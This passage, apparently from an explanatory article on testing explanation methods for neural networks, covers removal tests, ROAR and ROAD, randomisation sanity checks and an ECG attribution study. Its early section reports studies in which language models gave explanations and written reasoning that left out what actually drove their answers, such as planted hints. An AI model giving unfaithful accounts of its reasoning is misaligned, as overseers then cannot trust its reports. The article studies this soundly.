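Interventions can also mislead. Switching off a feature may have no effect because another part of the network compensates, just as occlusion misses redundant inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which patching worked by activating a different pathway from the one being studied, and others that found convincing causal explanations for random networks. It helps to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen features, with changes of the same size, and to check whether unrelated outputs change too. If changing a "cold" feature also disrupts arithmetic answers, its label is probably too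 narrow.

### Can a model explain itself?

When a language model is asked for its reasons, its answer is also generated text and may not describe the computation it used. The answer will usually be plausible because the model learned from human explanations. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another calculated the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

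Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can affect the answer because they become part of the model's input. The steps can still omit important influences on the answer. In another 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

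The percentages apply to two models from early 2025 and to hints that the researchers planted, so they aren't general rates of honesty or faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise concludes from earlier studies that written explanations are often unfaithful. It also cites 2026 work on models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. In that work, the models' intermediate "thoughts" often had no causal effect on the answer.

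A model's explanation of its output can still suggest what to test. If the explanation for rejecting a loan application is low income, the user can raise the income in the prompt and see whether the decision changes. When the model writes out its reasoning, the user can alter a step, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If reversing a supposedly decisive step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

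## Testing whether the highlighted features matter

If a heatmap is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should change the model's output more than deleting other features does. A removal test, also known as pixel-flipping when the inputs are images, checks this as follows:

1. Compute the attributions for one input and rank the features from highest to lowest.
2. Record the target output for the intact input.
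3. Replace the highest-ranked feature with an uninformative value and record the output again.
4. Continue down the ranking until a chosen share of the input is gone.
5. Plot the outputs against the share deleted and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.
6. Do the same with the features in random order, and average both results over many inputs.

Suppose a network scores an image for "dog" by adding 6 points for the head, 3 for the body, 1 for a ball and 0 for the sky. The image shows all four, so its score is 10.

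| Order of deletion | Outputs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, ball, sky | 10, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| Body, sky, head, ball | 10, 7, 7, 1, 0 | 5 |
| Random, on average | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5 |
| Sky, ball, body, head | 10, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 7.5 |

Removing features in the order given by the heatmap that ranks the body highest lowers the output at the first step, but overall this order does no better than a random one. The output eventually reaches 0 under every ranking, so a falling curve is weak evidence for a heatmap unless it is compared with the curve for a random order.

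Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the test to large photo collections. They measured the area over the curve, for which larger values are better:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

Here xₖ is the image after k deletions, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets. In each image, they replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours until 15.7% of the image was gone, and they repeated this ten times. LRP did best on all three data sets. Sensitivity analysis did worse than deleting squares in random order on one data set, whose images differed from the network's training images.

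Researchers should record the output that the heatmap explains. Many record accuracy instead, which *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises because a heatmap usually concerns one class, while the predicted label depends on all of them. In the earlier husky and wolf example, deleting the muzzle lowers both logits equally, so the prediction stays "husky" and accuracy doesn't change. Yet a heatmap that ranks the muzzle first is correct for the husky logit.

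### When the altered input causes the drop

The main weakness of the test is that the output may fall because the altered input is off-distribution, not because evidence is missing.

Suppose a grey square over the sky creates a sharp edge that lowers the dog score by 5, although the sky itself contributes nothing. The correct order (head, body, ball, sky) now gives an area of 1.875, while an incorrect order (sky, head, body, ball) gives a better area of 0.625.

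In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

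The choice of filling can also affect some classes more than others. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), a filled region may resemble sky, water or cloth, which interferes with tests for aeroplanes, boats and people. Random colours add sharp edges, which affect classes that the network recognises by their outlines.

Simple inpainting, which fills gaps with colours from the surroundings, doesn't fully solve the problem. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used it to test integrated gradients, and the score fell very fast at first and then levelled off. In one example, deleting 10% of the pixels made the score collapse, although the picture looked almost intact. Integrated gradients may have found pixels to which the network is unusually sensitive rather than its evidence for the class.

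Montavon and colleagues advise keeping altered images as close to real ones as possible. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this or to reduce the effect of unrealistic images on the result.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top 10% of pixels in each with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. The tester then repeats the procedure at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Because each new network is trained on altered images, the altered test images resemble its training data. A faster fall in test accuracy as more pixels are replaced counts as evidence for a better heatmap.

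On three photo collections, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the image without using the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

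ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels on three data sets, with five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight methods on small images and left out ImageNet for that reason.

A more fundamental objection is that ROAR tests different networks from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the data set. Suppose one feature predicts 95% of the labels correctly, another predicts 80%, and the network uses only the weaker one. A faithful heatmap marks the weaker feature, but a new network trained without that feature can still reach 95% accuracy by using the stronger one. An unfaithful heatmap marks the stronger feature, and a new network trained without it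 reaches only 80%. ROAR therefore gives the unfaithful heatmap the better score.

The same problem affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to support ROAR. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

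They conclude that retraining exposes a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model fitted to such data uses the uninformative features as suppressor variables, which cancel that noise in the informative ones. Deleting them damages the original model because it uses them, while retraining shows only that another model does not need them.

Redundant features also make ROAR harder to interpret, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore recommend testing at several levels of removal. ROAR is better suited to finding which features of a data set carry information than to auditing a particular network.

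### Filling gaps by interpolation

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem with ROAR. If every deleted pixel has the same colour, the retrained network can learn from the shape of the gaps. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a gap on the same side. The retrained network can use the gap to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

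To measure this, they trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing where pixels were deleted. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, it classified almost 80% of small photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. This may partly explain why some methods did worse than random under ROAR, since random gaps contain no information about the class.

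Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps harder to detect. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise:

new pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

If a missing pixel's direct neighbours are all 0.9 and its diagonal neighbours are all 0.3, its new value is 0.7 before the program adds noise. If some of those neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together.

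Rong and colleagues compared eight methods on small photographs, deleting the most relevant pixels first in one test and the least relevant first in another. When they replaced the deleted pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the network, the two tests' rankings of the methods had a correlation of −0.01. Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last among four related methods in one test and first in the other. When they filled in the deleted pixels by interpolation instead, the correlation over all eight methods rose to 0.61.

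Interpolation also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant features were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

ROAD's filling works because neighbouring pixels are similar, so *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as applicable only to images. It could probably be adapted to smooth signals such as ECGs, but a table of blood tests has no neighbouring values to average. Interpolation can also restore an isolated pixel almost exactly, so deleting that pixel has little effect, but it fills a large gap with a smooth patch that may still look strange.

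Testers can also fill gaps in an image with a generative model. *IBO* (2024) does this for pictures of tissue samples, using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. This requires training a second model and has the drawbacks already described for infilling.

Developers who control the original training can instead train the network from the start on images with a randomly placed patch missing. Images with gaps then resemble the training data, and the position of a gap contains no information about the class. The tester deletes each patch in turn and checks whether patches with larger attributions cause larger drops in the output. An auditor who receives a finished network can't use this method, and deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence.

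### Blurry heatmaps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the deleted area can matter more than how the area relates to the model. They deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, so neither choice contained any information about a network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

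| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR scores the random rectangle as a much better explanation than the random pixels. A method that highlights smooth blobs therefore has an advantage over one that marks single pixels, even if the blobs are in the wrong place.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing a method's heatmaps raised its ROAR results to the level of Grad-CAM's.

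Some of these improvements may be real rather than errors of the test. If a heatmap contains random noise, averaging neighbouring scores can make its ranking more accurate. The comparison between random pixels and random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because neither contained anything accurate to recover. It also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original ROAR study, where Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

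Song and colleagues recommend reporting each method's score along with the smoothness of its heatmaps. Researchers can also divide each image into fixed segments and use each method to rank them. The test then deletes areas of similar shape for every method, though a test with large segments can't show whether the fine details of a heatmap are right.

### Deleting in both directions

Deleting the most relevant features first and deleting the least relevant first measure different abilities of an explanation method. An example is f = 4 · max(a, b) + 3c, where a, b, c and an irrelevant feature d are all 1 and deleting a feature sets it to 0. The intact output is 7, and it stays at 7 if only a or only b is deleted, because the two are redundant.

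| Ranking | Area, most relevant first (lower is better) | Area, least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b, d | 2.875 | 5.125 | 2.25 |
| a, c, b, d | 3.625 | 5.375 | 1.75 |

The ranking with c at the top scores better when the most relevant features are removed first, because c is the only feature that the others can't replace. The ranking with a at the top scores better when the least relevant features are removed first, because a and c together are enough to keep the output at 7, and a alone preserves more of the output than c alone. Both results are valid, but the first area suits a user who wants to know which features the prediction needs, and the second suits one who wants a small set of features that supports the prediction.

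In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) combine the two by taking the difference between the areas. They tested this score with 40 ways of filling gaps and report that it ranked the explanation methods consistently. The AttnLRP comparison of transformer explanations used the same kind of score.

Subtracting an order's area from that of its reverse removes some of the effect of strange inputs. In the dog example, the correct order has an area of 2.5 and its reverse 7.5. If every deletion lowered the score by one extra point, whatever it covered, the areas would fall to 0.5 and 5.5, but the difference would still be 5. But the correction fails if the effect depends on which region is deleted. When only the grey square over the sky lowers the score, the wrong ranking that starts with the sky has a larger difference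 (3.75) than the correct one (1.25).

Computing the difference between the two areas requires about twice as many runs of the model, but still much less computation than retraining. The difference can hide which of the two abilities a method lacks, so it is best to report both areas as well. Rankings that are consistent across all 40 fillings could still be wrong, since the fillings could all favour the same kind of heatmap.

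### Tests with a known answer

Testers can also create data for which they know what the network has to use. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions about them. To answer "What colour is the small sphere?" reliably, a network has to use the sphere, and because a computer drew the scene, testers know exactly which pixels belong to it. The test doesn't alter the images, so it avoids the problem of strange inputs.

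There are several ways to score such a heatmap:

- The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest score lies on the object.
- Mass accuracy is the share of the total positive attribution that falls on the object.
- Rank accuracy takes as many top pixels as the object has and gives the share of them that fall on it.

If the positive scores add up to 50 and those on the sphere add up to 40, mass accuracy is 80%. If the sphere has 500 pixels and 300 of the 500 highest-ranked pixels lie on it, rank accuracy is 60%. If the sphere covers 2% of the image, a random heatmap would score about 2% on all three measures.

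As with hand-drawn boxes, the correct answer is less certain than it seems, because a network may compare the sphere with other objects to decide that it is small. A faithful heatmap could then mark those objects too.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces artificial birds with removable parts. A tester can remove a part such as the beak, measure how the network's output changes, and compare that change with the attribution for the part. The changes in output show which parts the network relies on, including any that a designer would not have expected it to use.

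Users can also plant a feature in their own data. For example, they can give each photograph a random label, A or B, and add a small mark to every photograph labelled A. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the label, so a network that does well on new photographs must use the mark, and the heatmaps for class A should highlight it. Heatmaps for class B are less useful because the evidence for B is the absence of a mark, which has no location.

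If the images keep their real labels and the mark only correlates with one of them, the network may use the mark, the original content or both. The tester then has to erase the mark from test images, or add it to images of other classes, and check whether the output changes. Without this test, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the mark could be wrong, or it could be correct because the network doesn't use the mark.

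Success in these tests is limited evidence that a method will work on real tasks. A planted mark is small, sharply bounded and independent of everything else in the picture, whereas the evidence for a lung disease may be faint, spread over a large area and correlated with age or the type of scanner. The network trained on the planted data also differs from the one trained on real data, and it may solve an easier problem in a simpler way.

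Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtle evidence if it can't find a conspicuous mark that the network certainly uses. The test is more relevant if the mark resembles the evidence the user hopes to find, for instance a faint texture instead of a bright square.

### Different tests, different winners

These scores are all meant to measure faithfulness or something close to it, but they often rank different methods highest. Sarpong and Commey write that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found very little agreement among tests that do not retrain the network. In their own tests, which replaced deleted pixels with a fixed colour, reversing the order of deletion removed any agreement between the rankings.

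The result also depends on how much of the input is deleted. In the 2020 test of integrated gradients, the score fell early and then levelled off, so stopping after deleting 10% of the pixels would have made the method look better than continuing to the end.

Recent work has not produced a conclusive standard test, and even ROAD still favours blurry heatmaps. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examine ten metrics on three collections of satellite and aerial images, because most metrics were developed for everyday photographs and may not suit such data. For example, if forest fills an entire satellite image, deleting the most relevant tenth leaves plenty of forest, so the network's score may hardly drop even when the heatmap is perfect.

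These choices can change which method scores best, so a researcher who tries several tests and reports only the most favourable one can make almost any method look good. A claim that a method is "the most faithful" means little without the name of the test, the values that replaced the deleted features, the order of deletion and the share deleted.

### A minimum test

For someone who has a trained network and one or two candidate methods, the following test is affordable and catches the most common errors:

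1. Choose the target output, the segments and the share to delete before looking at any results.
2. Delete segments in both orders, and use two fillings with different weaknesses. For photographs, these could be the average colour and noisy interpolation. For a table, they could be the average value and values from randomly chosen real cases.
3. Include a random ranking of the same segments. If the method must rank single pixels, blur the random scores as much as the heatmaps are blurred.
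4. Include a simple map that doesn't use the network, such as a Sobel edge map for photographs or the size of the signal at each moment for an ECG.
5. Run the test on a few hundred inputs, and calculate an interval for the average difference between the method and each control.

The interval should come from paired differences, because some inputs are easier to disrupt than others. Suppose that over 200 images, the area for a heatmap averages 0.04 less than the area for the edge map, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√200, or about 0.014, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. With 20 images it would run from about −0.05 to 0.13, which is too wide to show that the heatmap is better. If several images come from one patient, the calculation should treat the patient as the unit.

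A method that beats the random ranking but not the edge map may only be marking edges, which often matter to image networks. The user then learns little from its heatmaps that the photograph alone would not show. If the method beats both controls with one filling but loses with the other, the user should inspect the altered inputs and report both results. A method that beats both controls with both fillings has passed only for this network and this kind of input, so the user should repeat the test for each new network.

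## Testing whether the explanation depends on what the model learned

A map of the edges in a photograph can do well in a removal test, but it is the same for every network, including one that has learned nothing. Randomisation tests detect this problem by keeping the input and replacing what the network has learned with something random. If the heatmap stays the same, it contains no information about what the network learned.

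### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests. The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again for the same input.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
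4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

In a variant, the tester randomises only one layer, which shows how much the heatmap depends on that layer.

In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training examples, trains a second network of the same design until it has memorised the shuffled labels, and compares its heatmaps with those of the original network. For example, if both networks produce the same heatmaps for CT scans even though the second learned randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmaps can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

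Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large photo classifier, and on small networks for pictures of digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

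The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. A simple example with four pixels, in which every weight is 1 or −1, shows why.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained weight | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score in the trained network | 9 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| Random weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
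| Score in the random network | −9 | −8 | 1 | 0 |

The two rankings are identical when signs are ignored, so their rank correlation is 1, but it drops to −0.2 when signs are included. On Inception v3, the signed correlation likewise fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many more randomization steps. A user who displays absolute values could easily mistake the random network's heatmap for a real explanation.

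Even plain gradients produce structured heatmaps in an untrained convolutional network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the heatmap.

### The task affects the result

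A trained network and a random one may also produce similar heatmaps because of the images used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network can only respond to the digit, and a trained network should respond to it too, so we can learn little about the explanation method from similar heatmaps.

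They therefore designed tasks for which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Heatmaps for a random network marked both photographs. After fine-tuning on the task, the heatmaps marked only the espresso. This was true of guided backpropagation as well as plain gradients.

The evidence consists of example heatmaps, and telling two photographs apart is an easy test for an explanation method. Still, the heatmaps show that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the weights altogether. Guided backpropagation also did well on a randomisation test in the brain-scan study by Thomas and colleagues, which supports the same conclusion. But an unchanged heatmap is a warning to anyone explaining a particular network, whatever the cause, because an untrained network would have produced the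 same picture.

### Noise passes easily

Many testers measure similarity with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that it rewards noisy heatmaps. Leaving out a factor for the average values, SSIM compares two patches A and B by

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both patches have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6, the result is about 0.6. Now suppose the explanation method adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each heatmap. The covariance stays at 0.6, but the variances rise to 2 and the result falls to 0.3. The noisier method appears to depend more on the weights, although it only contains more noise. A method that returned pure noise would score close to 0, which counts as nearly perfect.

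Other measures have the same weakness, and they can disagree with one another. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a vision transformer, reports more similarity between original and randomised heatmaps with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. It also treats low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which goes too far because random noise would also give low similarity.

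### Randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact

The order of randomisation matters too. When a tester starts randomising at the output, the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful heatmap must therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this with VGG-16 when they randomised everything above layer 12.

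Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomized. Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 1, and their weights into the next layer are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The neuron with the smaller activation then makes the larger contribution, ignoring signs, in only about 6% of draws.

In ResNets, skip connections carry a layer's input past its weights. If the skip connection contributes 10 to a score and the weighted layer contributes 1, randomising the weights barely changes the score. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the network's 1,000 class scores before and after were clearly correlated. If an explanation changed completely after such a randomisation, it would misrepresent a network that had changed only a little.

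These effects may explain a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the weight test. They did clearly better than those methods when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Some of the researchers helped develop LRP, so the argument favours their own method, but their mathematical points don't depend on which method benefits. They also concede that removal tests use unrealistic inputs too.

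Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but can't rank methods that pass. To repair the test, they suggest comparing only the input features that the unrandomised layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that both repairs are hard to define in general and may need to be adapted to each architecture. They also mention randomising from the input upwards, which would destroy the strongly activated features first.

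A simpler safeguard is to report how much both the network's outputs and the heatmaps changed at each step. It also helps to compare the heatmaps of two trained networks, because if a method returns noise, its heatmaps will differ as much between those two as between a trained network and a random one.

### Twelve methods on heartbeats

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Signal or noise?*, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. Each input was a single representative heartbeat that software had computed from a ten-second recording. For each of nine findings, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten networks with different seeds, 90 in all. The average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was above 0.95 for every finding. They then applied 12 explanation methods to ECGs from 250 patients they had kept out of training.

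They first compared the methods with one another. Closely related methods sometimes agreed (GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.96), but methods from different families agreed little.

Next, the paper compares heatmaps of the same ECG from networks that differed only in their random seed. The average correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM, and most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. The paper's overall average of 0.52 is hard to reconcile with its averages for individual findings, which range from 0.54 to 0.62.

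The weight test used only one of the 90 networks, which detected atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original heatmaps fell for all methods within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUROC. It ended near zero for most methods but stayed above zero for saliency (the plain gradient), SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, even after every layer was random.

Finally, they ran a version of the removal test ROAD, replacing the highest-ranked 30% of the data points with interpolated, slightly noisy values, 1% at a time. AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance, for SmoothGrad. It fell to about 0.65 for saliency, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and to about 0.75 for most other methods. For Grad-CAM, AUROC was still 0.92, so the points Grad-CAM ranked highest mattered much less to the networks' predictions.

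Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are unsuitable for critical medical uses and should serve only as exploratory tools. The results justify caution, but they are mixed.

### Why SmoothGrad did well on two tests and not on the third

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method between seeds and the best at finding points that mattered, but it didn't depend fully on the learned weights. These findings are compatible. An edge map ignores the network, so it would have a correlation of 1 between seeds and fail the weight test completely. Some of SmoothGrad's consistency may similarly come from the shape of the heartbeat and the architecture that all the networks share.

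This shared part of the heatmap could still mark important points. A convolutional network, trained or not, may respond strongly to the steep main spike of a heartbeat, and flattening that spike would harm almost any ECG classifier. Arends and colleagues describe no comparison with a random ranking or a simple map of the signal's steepness. If the steepness map lowered AUROC as much as SmoothGrad did, we could infer little from SmoothGrad's success about what the networks had learned.

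Signs may also contribute to the remaining correlation. The researchers used the software package Captum, whose saliency function returns absolute values by default. If they kept that default, the correlation could reflect the effect in the four-pixel example, where the scores changed sign but kept the same sizes.

Song and colleagues found that ROAD tends to favour smooth heatmaps, which could have helped SmoothGrad. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM also produces smooth heatmaps and did worst.

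### Do differences between seeds count against a method?

Arends and colleagues treat the differences between seeds as a weakness of the methods, citing the condition that networks which return the same output for every input should get the same attributions. But two networks that each have an AUROC of 0.96 can make different errors and rely on different parts of the signal. The researchers themselves suggest that training from different starting points led to different but equally valid internal representations.

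Correct explanations can therefore differ, as they did for the two networks that used different copies of the same blood pressure reading. A method that always split the credit equally between the copies would give consistent explanations, but they would be wrong for both networks.

But all 12 methods explained the same networks, so differences between the networks can't by themselves account for the gap between 0.29 and 0.82. The methods measure different things, some of which may vary more between networks. Guided Grad-CAM may also be unstable because it contains a Grad-CAM map, and Grad-CAM's consistency varied more than any other method's.

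Two networks' heatmaps can differ because the networks differ or because the explanation method adds variation. To separate these causes, the user can occlude the same input segments for both networks and compare the drops in output. Suppose the heatmaps have a correlation of 0.5. If the drops also have a correlation of about 0.5, the networks probably differ about as much as their heatmaps do. If the drops have a correlation of 0.9, the networks respond to much the same segments, and the method is adding variation. The segments should be large enough to keep redundant features together.

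How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. A hospital that uses one particular network needs an explanation of that network, even if training with another seed would have led to a different explanation. A researcher who wants to find which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease can't rely on a result that appears in only three of ten networks.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent tests and a threshold of 5%, about 500 results will look significant by chance.

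*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks often have similar problems. It recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state an alternative that could have produced the same finding, test the explanation against that alternative, and report how uncertain the estimate is.

One alternative is that an untrained network would give the same result. To test it, the researcher chooses a number T that measures the finding and calculates it for the trained network and for B networks with random weights. The p-value is

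p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1)

Suppose a researcher claims that a network has learned to use the P wave. This small bump before the main spike of the heartbeat disappears in atrial fibrillation. T could be the share of attribution that falls on the P wave's usual position. If T is 30% in the trained network and lower in all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network also reaches 30%, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

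T has to match the claim being tested. For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between attributions and the actual effects of changing the input. But a good method should describe a random network accurately too. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input equals the effect of setting each feature to zero, whatever the weights are. The correlation would be 1 for every such network, trained or random, so a perfect method would fail to reach significance. This correlation measures whether the explanation is faithful, so it can't show whether the network learned anything.

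A finding can also change considerably depending on what the trained network is compared with. The paper's experiments used probes (small classifiers trained on a network's activations). On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions. On identifying nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since random layers pass on much of what is already in the word vectors.

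Researchers can test what the later layers add by keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only those layers. The paper does this for a small language model, using a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The probe explained about 45% of the variation from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. It did better with the trained layers than with the random ones. Other tests use shuffled labels or partly trained networks.

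Uncertainty estimates should cover the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the seed, the inputs and the settings, but they can't show which explanation is right when several fit equally well. The paper gives an example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. The network copies X to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, as does one that uses only B, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output changes to 1, which the explanation with only B can't predict. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation with only A. Without such interventions, the researcher should report both explanations.

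The paper doesn't apply these requirements to exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. It also calls beating a random network a low bar. Passing that test rules out the claim that training made no difference, but a trained network could still rely on a scanner label instead of the heart.

### Small changes to the input

Users also reasonably expect two nearly identical inputs to have similar explanations. A common test adds a little noise to the input and measures how much the attributions change. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the noise may also change the prediction. If it does, the explanation should change too. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the altered images when the random changes were up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when they were up to 0.06.

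The test accepts an altered image only if the network assigns it to the same class as the original and its logit stays within a set distance of the original's. Finding such images requires training a generative model for each input, which took about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray. The test then averages the distance between the original image's attributions and those of the altered images.

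They tested this measure on well-trained networks and on networks they had stopped training early. An older measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the two groups, while theirs ranked them in the same order. This suggests that their measure depends less on the quality of the network, though the ranking could still be wrong.

The measure has some weaknesses. Kiourti and colleagues allowed the logit to differ by as much as 5, so the network may have treated some of the "similar" images quite differently. Even identical logits can have different causes. For f = max(a, b), the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) both give 1, but the plain gradient is rightly nonzero only for a at the first input and only for b at the second. The distance also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying all of a method's scores by 0.1 would make the method look ten times as stable unless the tester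 normalises them first.

In these experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable and more faithful. These results seem to conflict with the ECG study, in which SmoothGrad found the most important points, because the two studies tested faithfulness differently. Kiourti and colleagues removed random groups of features and checked whether the drop in the logit matched the sum of the removed features' attributions. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, so its scores don't add up to such drops. The ECG test used only the ranking of the points.

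### A procedure

A user can combine these tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Repeat runs.** If the method uses random samples, check that it uses enough of them for repeated runs to give nearly the same scores.
2. **Small changes.** Add slight noise to the input or shift it by a pixel. Keep the altered inputs that have the same predicted class and nearly the same target output, and compare their heatmaps with the original.
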